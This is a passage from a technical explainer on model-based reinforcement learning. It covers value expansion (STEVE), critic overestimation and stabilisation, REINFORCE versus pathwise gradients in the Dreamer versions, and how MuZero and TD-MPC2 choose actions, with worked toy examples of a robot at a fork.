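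Having to choose H separately for each robot is a weakness, since the best length depends on how good the model and the critic are at that moment. Buckman, Hafner and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Ensemble Value Expansion*, replaced the fixed choice with a weighted average over all lengths up to H, in a method called STEVE. It trains four transition models, four reward predictors and four critics, which gives up to 64 versions of the target for each length. The more these versions disagree, the less weight that length receives:

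weight of length i ∝ 1 / (variance of the targets of length i)

Suppose the targets for the right turn that rely on the critic's V(R) average 3.6, with a variance of 1, and those that rely on the model's reward at R average 7.2, with a variance of 4. The weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the combined target is 4.32, and the robot correctly goes left. A plain average would have given 5.4. But if the reward predictors all made the same mistake and their variance was only 0.25, the combined target would be 6.48. Buckman and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect only disagreement, because they could not find a reliable way to estimate bias.

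In a toy chain of states with a perfect model, fixed-length value expansion and STEVE both needed about a fifth as many samples as ordinary TD learning. When the model jumped to a random state 10% of the time, fixed-length value expansion diverged, but STEVE still found the right values with half the samples TD learning needed. On simulated robots, STEVE matched or beat both DDPG and value expansion on every task. On the hardest tasks, including several humanoid ones, it was the only method to learn much within 5 million frames.

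Buckman and colleagues also tried the same ensembles with other weights, including fixed λ weights of 0.25 and 0.75. All of these versions improved quickly and then fell behind plain DDPG, which suggests that adapting the weights to each case mattered, but they ran each version only twice. On the most complex humanoid, STEVE also stopped giving much weight to the model almost immediately, so some of its gain there may have come from averaging several critics. Longer rollouts still helped, however, which is evidence against that explanation.

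### How much a better model helps the critic

In *Diminishing Return of Value Expansion Methods*, Palenicek, Lutter and colleagues (2024) tested whether model errors are the main obstacle to value expansion by using the simulator as a perfect model. They ran five control tasks with rollouts of up to 30 steps and nine random seeds. When they used the rollouts to improve the critic's targets in Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), another agent without a world model, performance stopped rising once rollouts reached at most five steps. The perfect model raised final performance by up to about 20% on average, and on many individual tasks its learning curve looked much like that of the learned model.

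The Retrace method builds multi-step targets from recorded experience and corrects for the older actor's choices. It did about as well as the learned model and ran up to 15 times faster.

Part of the explanation may be that the critic had less to gain than the theory suggests. The average target hardly changed with rollout length, so the critic's own estimates were already close to the true returns. The targets became much noisier as rollouts grew longer, but neither reducing that noise nor changing the discount factor restored the benefit. Palenicek and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck lies elsewhere, but they do not identify it.

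This result covers agents that train on recorded states and use the model to improve their estimates. Palenicek and colleagues excluded agents that treat imagined states as extra training data, because those agents clearly benefit from a better model. DreamerV3 does both, so the result is only partial evidence about it. The tasks also did not include the humanoids on which STEVE had its largest lead.

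### Why noisy estimates come out too high

A critic's errors can mislead the robot even when the world model is perfect. Suppose the right turn now leads to a second fork, where both exits are worth exactly 4. The critic's estimate for each exit is independently 1 or 7 with equal probability, so it is correct on average. But if the robot values the second fork by the higher of the two estimates, it will use 7 unless both are 1. The fork's estimated value therefore averages 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 1 = 5.5. The right turn at the first fork then appears to be worth 4.95 on average instead of 3.6, and looks better than the left turn.

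Taking the maximum over value estimates favors those with positive errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) proves that this happens whenever the estimates are right on average but not all exact, whatever the source of the errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that the bias spreads, because the inflated value of a state becomes part of the target for every state that leads to it.

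The actor learns to prefer actions that the critic rates highly, so the critic can overestimate returns even if the agent never computes a maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved this under mild assumptions for actors that follow the gradient of the critic's estimate. They also measured it in DDPG on two simulated robots, one walking and one hopping. The critic's average estimate over 10,000 states was clearly higher than the average return the agent obtained over 1,000 episodes. They also describe a feedback loop, in which the critic overrates a poor action, the actor chooses it more often, and the next targets include the overrated value.

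One remedy, double Q-learning, chooses the exit with one critic and takes that exit's value from another. If the two critics' errors are independent, the second fork's value averages 4, the correct value. In practice, the critics learn from the same stored experience and from each other's estimates, so their errors are related. Fujimoto and colleagues found that double Q-learning reduced the overestimation but did not eliminate it.

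They therefore used the lower of the two estimates. In their agent, TD3, both critics train towards the same target:

y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

At the second fork, this gives 3.25 on average, which is too low. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimation does less damage than overestimation, because the actor tends to avoid underrated actions and so their errors spread less. But the robot could also neglect a good action that both critics underrate. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) shows that, in a standard model of these errors, both double Q-learning and the version with the minimum can have several approximate solutions, some of them not optimal. The minimum also fails where both critics are wrong in the same direction, for instance when both overrate an unfamiliar imagined state that the actor then learns to seek out.

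### Why the critic's values can grow without limit

Apart from being overestimated, the critic's values can also fail to settle. This happens only when training combines all of bootstrapping, function approximation (a network whose parameters affect many states at once) and off-policy data, which comes from different behaviour than the critic is evaluating. Textbooks often call this combination the deadly triad.

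The critic's value estimates can diverge even with only two states and one parameter, w. Suppose the critic gives the first state a value of w and the second a value of 2w. Every reward is 0, so w should be 0, but it starts at 1. When the critic trains on the step from the first state to the second, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the TD error is 0.9 × 2w − w = 0.8w. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore raises w by 8%. But the same update raises the second state's value by twice as much, so the target moves further from the first state's value. After 50 such updates, w is about 47.

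Training on the step out of the second state would fix this. The episode ends there with a reward of 0, so the TD error is −2w and the update cuts w by 40%. Alternating the two updates takes w to 0. The problem arises if the stored data don't include that step, for example because an earlier actor always took a different action in the second state. Removing either of the other ingredients also stops the growth. A table with a separate entry for each state would leave the second state's value fixed, and a target made only of real rewards would be 0.

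Even a critic that does not diverge can accumulate errors. Fujimoto and colleagues show that if training leaves a TD error δ at each step, the critic's estimate equals the expected discounted sum of r − δ rather than of the reward r. With DreamerV3's discount factor, an average TD error of −0.01 per step would inflate the value by about 3.3.

A world model removes part of the off-policy problem. The current actor chooses the actions in an imagined rollout, so the critic learns from the behaviour it evaluates. The starting states still come from older experience, which caused the mismatch in Feinberg and colleagues' experiments.

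### Stabilising the critic

The usual way to steady the targets is to compute them with an older copy of the critic, called a target network. DQN, an agent with a critic but no separate actor, copies the critic's parameters into the target network at fixed intervals and leaves the target network unchanged in between, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. DDPG and TD3 instead move the target network's parameters slightly towards the critic's at every update.

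With w frozen at 1 in the target network, the target for the first state in the example stays at 1.8, and the critic's estimate settles there. When the agent updates the target network, the target rises to 3.24. Freezing w slows the growth but doesn't reverse it, so the agent still needs data from the second state.

DreamerV3 uses the current critic to compute its targets, the λ-returns. It also keeps a moving average of the critic's parameters, which mostly reflects the last 50 or so updates, and adds a loss that pulls the critic's predictions towards those of the averaged version. Hafner and colleagues set the critic's output weights to zero at the start, because random initial weights could produce large false value predictions that delayed learning.

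DreamerV3's critic predicts a probability distribution over returns instead of a single number. At R, it can put 0.6 on a return of 0 and 0.4 on 10, rather than just giving the average of 4, which never occurs. The possible returns form a set of bins, spaced further apart as the numbers get larger. If a target falls between two bins, the training signal divides the probability between them, so a target of 9 would put 0.2 on a bin at 5 and 0.8 on a bin at 10. Because the critic learns probabilities, a return of 10,000 doesn't cause a much larger update than a return of 10. On 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that this way of predicting rewards and values was among the techniques that contributed most to performance. It doesn't correct bias in the targets, so if they are too high on average, the predicted distribution will be too.

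The final remedy is to train the critic on real rewards as well. DreamerV3 computes λ-returns along recorded sequences, using the recorded rewards and the values estimated by imagined rollouts that start from the states in those sequences. The critic's loss on these returns has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for its loss on imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues added it for environments where rewards are hard to predict.

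At the fork, suppose the model predicts an average payout of 8 at R, while the recorded payouts average 4. If R appears equally often in both kinds of data, the critic's estimate settles at (8 + 0.3 × 4)/1.3, or about 7.1. The right turn still looks better than the left, so the robot won't change course until the model improves.

DreamerV3 and TD3 differ in which remedies they use:

| Fault | Remedy | DreamerV3 | TD3 |
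|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | Lower of two critics | No | Yes |
| Targets that move with the critic | Slowly changing copy | Yes, as an extra loss | Yes, to compute targets |
| Returns of very different sizes | Distribution over returns | Yes | No |
| Wrong rewards in imagined rollouts | Training on real data | Yes, at a lower weight | Real data only |

DreamerV3 can manage with one critic probably because the critic estimates the value of states under the current actor. Its targets average over the actions that the actor samples, rather than using the action with the highest estimate. This reduces the risk of overestimation but doesn't remove it, because the actor's training can still favour actions whose estimates are too high by chance.

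Both designs remain in use. R2-Dreamer (2026) keeps DreamerV3's critic. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on TD3 and keeps its twin critics. It also keeps TD3's practice of adding a little random noise to the actions in the critic's targets, so that similar actions receive similar values and the actor has fewer narrow, accidental peaks to exploit.

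## How the actor learns from the model and the critic

The λ-return scores an imagined rollout, and training then adjusts the actor's parameters θ to make later rollouts score higher. One method, REINFORCE, makes actions that scored well more likely, without calculating how the score depends on the action. The other differentiates the score to calculate how a small change in the action would affect it.

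### REINFORCE

Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. After sampling an action aₜ in state sₜ, the agent changes the actor's parameters in proportion to

(Yₜ − V(sₜ)) · ∇θ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)

The first factor estimates the advantage. The second is the direction to move θ to make the sampled action more likely, so a negative estimate moves θ the opposite way.

Suppose the robot's actor has a single parameter, with π(left) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At θ = 0 the robot tosses a coin, so V(fork) = 4.05. The derivative of ln π is 0.5 for a left turn and −0.5 for a right turn. With a learning rate of 1 and λ = 1, so that the payout at R counts directly, one update has three possible outcomes:

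| Imagined rollout | Chance | Return | Advantage | Change in θ | New π(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5 | 4.5 | +0.45 | +0.225 | 0.56 |
| Right, R pays 10 | 0.2 | 9 | +4.95 | −2.475 | 0.08 |
| Right, R pays nothing | 0.3 | 0 | −4.05 | +2.025 | 0.88 |

The average change is +0.225, which equals the slope of the expected return at θ = 0, so REINFORCE is unbiased. But its variance is high, and one rollout in five pushes the robot strongly towards the wrong turn.

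Subtracting V(sₜ) already reduces the variance of the change from 6.5 to 2.4 while keeping the average the same. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, which introduced DreamerV2, that the critic's estimate can serve as a baseline because it does not depend on the action.

REINFORCE is unbiased only with respect to the scores it receives. With λ = 0 and the faulty critic that puts V(R) at 8, the average change is −0.675, which moves the actor towards the right turn.

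### Differentiating the predicted return

A robot can't turn slightly more left than left, so the second method is easiest to see with a continuous action, such as the motor power a. For a rollout of one step, the predicted return is r + γV(s′), and the chain rule gives

dY/dθ = [∂r/∂a + γ · ∂V/∂s′ · ∂s′/∂a] · ∂a/∂θ

Suppose one more unit of power lowers the predicted reward by 0.3 and moves the robot 0.5 metres further, where the critic's value rises by 2 per metre. With γ = 0.9, the predicted return changes by −0.3 + 0.9 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.6 per unit of power, so the actor should use more power. The agent gets this gradient, called a pathwise gradient, from a single rollout, without trying a second power setting. The agent keeps the weights of the world model and the critic fixed while it updates the actor, since otherwise it could raise the predicted return simply by making them predict higher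 rewards and values.

The actor usually samples its actions, and a random draw has no derivative. Drawing the noise ε first and then computing a = μ + σε makes the action a differentiable function of the actor's outputs μ and σ. Heess, Wayne and colleagues (2015) used this method, called reparameterization, in *Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients* to extend pathwise gradients to random policies and random environments.

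For a robot with 20 motors, a pathwise gradient shows how to adjust each motor, while REINFORCE has only one number for all 20 and needs many samples to work out which motor made the difference. But the pathwise gradient needs the model's slopes to be right, and training the model to predict accurately doesn't guarantee that. An error of 0.01 × sin(100a) metres in the predicted position never exceeds a centimetre, but it can make the slope wrong by 1. In the example, that slope error could change the bracket from 0.6 to −1.2 and make the actor reduce the power.

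Discrete actions need a further approximation, the straight-through gradient. The model receives the action that the actor sampled, such as (1, 0) for left, but the derivative is calculated as if the model had received the actor's probabilities. This calculation depends on how the model's output would change if the action moved from (1, 0) towards something like (0.99, 0.01). Such an action never occurs in the data, so the gradient is biased.

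| | REINFORCE | Pathwise gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Needs from the model | Realistic rollouts and rewards | Correct slopes as well |
| Bias | Only from errors in the scores | Also from wrong slopes and straight-through steps |
| Variance | High | Low over short rollouts |
| Discrete actions | No change needed | Straight-through approximation |

### Why long chains of derivatives fail

Over several steps, an early action affects a late reward through every state in between. The derivative therefore contains a product with one factor for each transition:

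∂s₁₆/∂s₁ = ∂s₁₆/∂s₁₅ · … · ∂s₃/∂s₂ · ∂s₂/∂s₁

Each factor includes the actor's response, because a change in the state also changes the next action. Over 15 steps, the product is about 51 if every factor is 1.3 and about 0.005 if every factor is 0.7. DreamerV3's discount factor has little effect over this many steps, since 0.997¹⁵ is about 0.96.

When the product vanishes, the actor gets almost no signal about the later effects of its actions, and when it explodes, a few rollouts can determine the whole update. For example, if half the rollouts in a batch have factors of 1.3 and the other half have factors of 0.7, the first half's derivatives are about 10,000 times larger. With more than one state variable, each factor is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, which can stretch some directions and shrink others.

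In *Gradients Are Not All You Need* (2021), Metz, Freeman and colleagues traced exploding gradients to the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. They described the same failure in physics simulations, recurrent networks and the training of learned optimizers. It is a form of chaos, in which tiny changes grow exponentially. A more accurate model would not fix it, because the true derivatives are also huge.

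A learned model's derivatives also contain errors. Heess and colleagues pointed out that these errors can compound as gradients pass backward through a rollout, just as prediction errors compound as the rollout goes forward. They dealt with this in two ways.

"Learning Continuous Control Policies by Stochastic Value Gradients" calculates derivatives along real trajectories instead of imagined ones. For each recorded step, it works out what noise would have made the model produce the state that really followed, then differentiates the model at that point. The model supplies only the derivatives, so its prediction errors can't make the trajectory drift from what really happened. The paper also uses a critic to shorten the chain of derivatives. Its SVG(1) algorithm differentiates through one model step and then through the critic, using the same formula as for the motor power. SVG(∞) differentiates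 through the whole trajectory without a critic, and SVG(0) uses a critic Q(s, a) and no model. DDPG and TD3 train their actors in much the same way as SVG(0).

Heess and colleagues tested these algorithms on simulated tasks that included swimming, grabbing with a robot arm and running on two legs. SVG(1) performed well on all of them, even when they limited the capacity of the model or the critic. A version that also reused old experience did significantly better than every other algorithm they tested. They argued that the choice between SVG(1) and SVG(0) depends on whether the model or the value function is easier to learn. They expected a model to help most when the reward function changes but the environment does not.

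Amos, Stanton and colleagues returned to the idea in *On the Model-Based Stochastic Value Gradient for Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2020), training the critic without the model and using the model only for the actor's gradient. This fairly simple agent outperformed leading model-free agents, including on a simulated humanoid that most model-based agents could not control. Both studies support using pathwise gradients for continuous actions when a critic shortens the chain, but neither is evidence that long chains work.

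### The estimators in each version of Dreamer

The first Dreamer relied entirely on pathwise gradients. In *Dream to Control*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) differentiated the λ-return through up to 15 imagined steps. They argued that agents using REINFORCE need a baseline to reduce variance, whereas Dreamer could use the critic's slope directly. DDPG and similar agents also use the critic's slope, but they don't differentiate through transitions.

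On 20 control tasks with image inputs, Dreamer averaged 823 points after 5 million steps. PlaNet, which had a similar world model but searched for actions instead of training an actor, averaged 332. The best model-free agent, D4PG, reached 786 after 100 million steps. These scores show that pathwise gradients can work over 15 steps on such tasks, but not that they work better than REINFORCE, because Dreamer differed from the other agents in more than its gradient estimator.

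DreamerV2 changed the stochastic state from continuous numbers to categories and was built to play Atari games, which have discrete actions. A pathwise gradient now had to pass through straight-through steps in both the actions and the latent states. Hafner and colleagues therefore combined the two estimators:

L = −ρ · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) · sg(Yₜ − V(sₜ)) − (1 − ρ) · Yₜ − η · H

Here sg means that the agent treats the quantity in brackets as a constant, and H is an entropy bonus. They expected the pathwise term to speed up early learning and REINFORCE to lead to a better final policy. But they used only REINFORCE (ρ = 1) for Atari and only pathwise gradients (ρ = 0) for continuous control, because each worked substantially better in that setting.

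Hafner and colleagues also compared straight-through gradients, REINFORCE and a mixture of the two on 55 Atari games, using a slightly earlier version of the agent. Straight-through gradients alone did worse than the mixture on 44 games and better on 5. REINFORCE alone did worse than the mixture on 24 and better on 18. So the agent depended mostly on REINFORCE in Atari, although the mixture helped a lot in a few games, such as *James Bond* and *Seaquest*. They suspected that straight-through gradients did worse because of their bias, but didn't measure the bias.

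The 2023 preprint of DreamerV3 kept this division between discrete and continuous actions. Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar (2026) note in *Latent Imagination for Parameterized Action Spaces* that the current version uses REINFORCE for both. The main text of the DreamerV3 paper doesn't explain the change. One possible reason is that DreamerV3's latent states are categorical, so even with continuous actions, a pathwise gradient has to go through a biased straight-through step at every transition. Descriptions of DreamerV3 can be confusing on this point. For instance, Bredis and colleagues give the REINFORCE loss for NE-Dreamer, but also write that the gradients for continuous actions pass through the world model.

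| Version | Discrete actions | Continuous actions | Entropy weight η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Straight-through | Pathwise | No bonus; adds noise to actions |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | REINFORCE | Pathwise | 0.001 for Atari, 0.0001 for continuous control |
| DreamerV3 (2023 preprint) | REINFORCE | Pathwise | 0.0003 |
| DreamerV3 (current) | REINFORCE | REINFORCE | 0.0003 |

### The entropy bonus and return normalisation

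An actor that becomes certain too early stops exploring. The entropy bonus counteracts this by rewarding the actor for spreading its probability over several actions:

H = −Σₐ π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

At the fork, a coin toss has an entropy of 0.69, a policy that turns left nine times in ten has 0.33, and one that always turns left has 0. The current DreamerV3 minimizes this actor loss, summed over the steps of an imagined rollout:

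L = −sg((Yₜ − V(sₜ)) / max(1, S)) · ln π(aₜ | sₜ) − η · H

The right η depends on the size of the rewards. A bonus that encourages exploration when returns are around 1 has no noticeable effect when they are around 1,000. DreamerV2 needed an η ten times larger for Atari than for continuous control. DreamerV3 instead divides large advantages by S, the range of recent returns. S is a moving average of the difference between the 95th and 5th percentiles of the λ-returns in each batch. Using percentiles prevents a few unusually easy episodes from determining the scale.

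DreamerV3 divides returns by max(1, S), so it shrinks large returns but never enlarges small ones. Hafner and colleagues explain that when rewards are rare, nearly all returns are close to zero and most of the variation is noise. Dividing by a very small range would enlarge that noise, and the actor would commit to an action because of it.

The fork shows the effect of this threshold. For a single choice between two actions, the expected loss is lowest when the odds of left against right are exp(d / (η · max(1, S))), where d is the difference between the two expected returns. Normally d = 0.9. If S is 9, the exponent is 0.9 / (0.0003 × 9), or about 333, so the robot almost always turns left. Multiplying all rewards by 1,000 leaves the exponent unchanged. If the rewards are 1,000 times smaller, S falls to 0.009 and max(1, S) is 1. The exponent is then 0.0009 / 0.0003 = 3, and the best policy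 turns left only 95% of the time. Without the threshold, the exponent would still be 333, even if the difference in returns came from an error in the critic.

Hafner and colleagues tested DreamerV3's techniques on 14 tasks. Return normalisation made the second-largest difference on average, after the world model's KL losses. Like the other techniques, it was essential on some tasks and may have made no difference on others.

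### Separate estimators for the two parts of an action

Some actions have a discrete part and a continuous part. A football-playing agent chooses whether to kick or shoot, and then where to aim. Cilan, Muhacıroğlu and Bekar built HyLI, an agent with a DreamerV3-style world model, for such actions. It trains the aim with a pathwise gradient through the model, without differentiating through the critic for this part of the loss. If the discrete choice learned by REINFORCE, an option that the actor rarely samples would rarely get its aim improved, so its returns would stay low and the actor would sample it even less.

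HyLI therefore uses the model to try every option, or a selection if there are more than 16, for one step from each imagined state. It scores each option as the predicted reward plus the critic's discounted value, and raises Σⱼ π(j)Vⱼ, the average score weighted by the actor's probabilities. At the fork, HyLI would score both turns on each visit. With accurate values of 4.5 and 3.6, θ would change by 0.225 every time, whereas REINFORCE only averages this change over many noisy rollouts. HyLI also uses each option's score to train that option's aim, whether or not the actor chose the option.

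HyLI had the highest average score on five of seven simulated benchmarks. It reached 90% of the published score of HyAR, the strongest model-free agent in the comparison, in 2.4 times fewer steps. DLPA, which plans with a model before every action, needed even fewer steps on five of the tasks.

Cilan and colleagues didn't test the separation of estimators on its own. In the closest test, they replaced the two-part actor with a purely continuous one, which scored every option and executed the one with the highest score. With the same replay method and without the extra one-step trials, the success rate fell from 0.63 to 0.31 on the Hard Goal task and from 0.67 to 0.57 on the easier Goal task. The smaller drop could be due to chance, given five seeds. Replacing the actor changed how it represents actions as well as how it learns, so the estimator may explain only part of the difference.

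Adding the one-step trials raised the success rate by 0.16 on Hard Goal and 0.09 on Goal. Removing them from the finished agent lowered it by only 0.04 on each, because the agent's other components partly made up for the loss. The trials made each training update 1.4 to 2.6 times slower. Trained agents finish an episode of Goal or Hard Goal in three to six decisions, so these experiments provide little evidence about long chains of derivatives.

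Gradients can also vanish inside the actor. HyLI keeps the aim within bounds with a tanh function, which is almost flat for large inputs. At an input of 3, its slope is about 0.01. In an early version, two of five runs on Hard Goal got stuck with the aim at its limit and almost no gradient to bring it back. The finished agent has a small penalty that pulls large tanh inputs towards zero.

### Gradients through a simulator

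Engineers often know the physics of a robot's body well, but not how other objects will move. *DiffDreamer* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a four-rotor drone to fly through moving gates using a learned world model to predict the gates and a differentiable simulator to calculate the drone's position, speed and rotation. Both run forward together on the same actions. The actor takes the outputs of both as input, but its gradients flow back only through the simulator, because DiffDreamer treats the world model's latent state as a constant.

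DiffDreamer's reward has two parts. The rewards for moving towards the gate and flying smoothly change gradually with the drone's motion, so DiffDreamer differentiates them directly. Passing a gate earns a fixed reward and missing it earns nothing, so the slope of that reward is zero almost everywhere. DiffDreamer therefore trains a critic to predict future gate rewards and uses the slope of the critic's prediction to update the actor.

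Li and colleagues counted how many gates each agent passed in 512 steps, with gates moving at up to 1, 1.5 or 2 metres per second:

| Agent | 1 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDreamer | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| PPO (model-free) | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Model predictive control (planning, tuned by policy search) | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| Simulator gradients without a world model | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| DreamerV3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

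Without the gate reward, DiffDreamer passed 2, 2 and 0 gates, and without the motion rewards it passed 7, 4 and 2. In a second task, which was to follow a fast-moving target, DiffDreamer's average distance error was 0.38 metres, compared with 1.00 for DreamerV3 and 0.84 for simulator gradients alone.

Training with simulator gradients alone gave poor racing results, which shows that good derivatives of the drone's motion are not enough if the agent can't predict the gates or learn from the gate reward. The comparison with DreamerV3 is less informative about gradients, because DiffDreamer starts with a calibrated model of the drone, while DreamerV3 has to learn the drone's physics from experience. Li and colleagues didn't test a version that let gradients through the world model, so it isn't clear how much blocking them contributed.

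The researchers flew the trained policies on a real drone as a proof of concept, using an external motion-capture system to track the positions of the drone and the gates. They have not tried the method on other robots, and they caution that collisions and other sudden changes can make a simulator hard to differentiate. A simulator of a walking robot would have this problem at every step, when a foot hits the ground.

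## Who chooses the action at run time

At run time, Dreamer takes the action its trained actor outputs for the current latent state. MuZero and TD-MPC2 also have an actor, a critic and a world model, but they search through the model before every move and use the actor's output to guide the search. An error in the critic can change their next action, whereas in Dreamer it affects behaviour only after further training has changed the actor.

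### Dreamer follows its actor

For each new image, the world model updates its memory and encodes the image, and the agent then samples an action from the actor's probabilities. The agent doesn't use the critic, the reward predictor or the dynamics predictor to choose the action. The world model's memory and encoder produce the actor's input, so if the encoder gave the fork and an ordinary corner the same code, the actor might be unable to tell them apart.

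Suppose the robot runs Dreamer with an out-of-date actor that gives turning right a probability of 0.8. The robot then turns right four times in five, even if the critic and world model are perfect.

### MuZero's tree search

MuZero uses the actor's probabilities to decide which futures to examine. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, adapted the search from AlphaZero, a board-game program that had been given the rules. MuZero has to learn a model instead. Its search builds a tree in which each node is a latent state and each branch is an action:

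1. The encoder turns recent observations into a latent state, which becomes the root of the tree.
2. From the root, the search repeatedly takes the action with the highest score until it reaches one it has not tried.
3. The model predicts the reward and the next latent state for that action. The actor and the critic then give action probabilities and a value for the new state.
4. The search adds up the discounted rewards along the path and the discounted value at its end. It averages this total into the estimate for each action on the path, counting from that action onwards.
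5. The search repeats steps 2 to 4, 50 times per move in Atari and 800 times in board games. The agent then samples a move according to how often the search visited each action at the root.

The score in step 2 is

score(a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(a | s) · √N / (1 + N(a))

Here Q is the average estimate so far, P is the actor's probability, N(a) is the number of visits to the action and N is the total for all actions in that state. MuZero's c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly, reaching 1.29 after 800 visits. The second term is larger for actions to which the actor gives a high probability, but it shrinks for each action as the search visits it. MuZero also rescales Q to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest values in the tree, so that large rewards don't outweigh the actor's probabilities.

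For the fork, it is simpler to divide the values by 10, which gives 0.45 for left and 0.36 for right. With the out-of-date actor and c = 1, the scores are:

| Visits (left, right) | Score for left | Score for right | Next simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2 | 0.45 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.58 | 0.36 + 0.8 × 2/3 = 0.89 | Right |
| 20, 80 | 0.45 + 0.2 × 10/21 = 0.55 | 0.36 + 0.8 × 10/81 = 0.46 | Left |

After 20 visits to left and 80 to right, the search has started to favour left, but the robot samples its move in proportion to the visit counts. If the search stopped there, the robot would still turn right 80% of the time. Late in training, MuZero raises the counts to the fourth power before sampling, which would increase this to 99.6%.

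A bad actor therefore has more influence when the search is short. If the two values stay fixed and the search starts from zero, 50 simulations split into about 17 for left and 33 for right, while 800 split into about 575 for left and 225 for right. Training reduces the actor's error because the visit shares become the actor's targets. After the short search, the target for left is 0.34 instead of 0.2, and the next search starts from a better actor.

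More simulations also shift influence from the critic to the model. The first simulation to reach R uses the critic's value for R, while later ones continue past R and use the model's predicted payout. If the critic is correct but the model predicts an average payout of 8, the estimate for the right turn rises from 3.6 after one visit to 5.4 after two and 6.84 after ten.

In Go, MuZero played slightly better than AlphaZero, and it still matched AlphaZero, which searches with a perfect model, when both had 10 seconds per move instead of the usual 0.1. Longer searches helped less in Atari, where the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. MuZero also played Atari well when it followed the actor alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the actor had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training.

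### Where search helps MuZero

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested this by removing the search from different parts of MuZero. They used eight tasks: three simulated robots, three video games (including Pac-Man-style ones), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a 9 × 9 board. Scores are scaled so that a randomly initialized actor gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%, and the table gives the median across tasks.

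| Use of the full search | Score |
|---|---|
| None (training targets look one step ahead) | 46.7% |
| Computing training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the gain over the one-step version came from using search during training. Searching after training made a large difference only in Go and Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum. Similarly, He and colleagues found that planning improved only modestly or not at all on MuZero's trained actor.

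Searching only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance, even in Sokoban and Go. Increasing the search budget to 625 simulations after training lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points, possibly because model errors build up. When the real simulator replaced the learned model, larger budgets helped, but typically by only about 2 points.

Hamrick and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the actor's probabilities. Performance fell sharply, even with the real simulator. With five simulations, the search could try each of Sokoban's five actions once and choose the one with the highest value, but this did much worse than following the actor alone. Since the simulator was perfect, the likely cause is that the critic's values were wrong for actions that the actor rarely takes. The actor's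 probabilities therefore keep the search away from states where the critic is unreliable, as well as saving time.

These experiments measured performance after a large, fixed amount of training, mostly in environments with little randomness. They don't show how much search helps an agent with little data. They included a test on new mazes in a small Pac-Man game, where searching with the learned model helped very slightly.

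### TD-MPC2's planner

A tree search needs a manageable list of actions, but a robot's motors can take any power within a range. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, use model predictive control, which plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first and then plans again. The planning method, called MPPI, keeps a bell curve for each motor at each future step and gradually moves the curves towards better actions:

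1. The encoder turns the observation into a latent state z₀.
2. The planner starts from the plan it made at the previous step, shifted forward by one.
3. It draws up 512 sequences of three actions. The actor proposes 24 of them, and the rest come from the bell curves.
4. The model runs each sequence forward, and the planner scores it using the predicted rewards and the critic.
5. The planner keeps the 64 best sequences and moves the curves to their weighted average and spread.
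6. After six rounds of this, or eight for robots with 20 or more action dimensions, the robot carries out an action drawn from the curves for the first step.

The score of a sequence is

r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + γ²r̂₂ + γ³Q(z₃, a₃)

where the actor supplies the last action, a₃. Better sequences count for more in the average, with weights proportional to exp(0.5 × score). For example, if two sequences start with a motor power of 0.2 and 0.6 and score 4 and 6, their weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the new average power is 0.49.

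The planner predicts more than 9,000 steps for every real one (six rounds of 512 three-step sequences), but the plan covers very little of the future. With γ = 0.99 and the same reward on every step, the critic's estimate makes up 97% of the return, about the same share as in DreamerV3's 15-step rollouts. The planner therefore mainly finds actions that lead to states the critic values highly.

Hansen and colleagues ran TD-MPC2 on 104 continuous-control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It outperformed DreamerV3, the model-free agent SAC and the original TD-MPC in all four groups of tasks. In the hardest manipulation task, picking up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other agents failed to learn within the same number of steps. On ten tasks with image inputs, it performed about as well as DreamerV3. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 overview,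 still ranks it among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness and transfer between tasks as open problems.

The three agents divide the choice of action as follows:

| | Dreamer | MuZero | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Chooses the action | Guides the search | Proposes 24 sequences and the final action of each plan |
| Model | Encodes the situation | Also predicts the results of actions | Also predicts the results of actions |
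| Critic | Not used | Values each new state in the tree | Values the end of each sequence |
| Final choice | Sample from the actor | Sample by visit counts | Sample from the optimized bell curve |

### Planning in the background or at decision time

Dreamer plans in the background, using the model during training to improve its actor and critic, so it computes little when it acts. TD-MPC2 plans at decision time. MuZero does both, because its search chooses the move and also supplies training targets.

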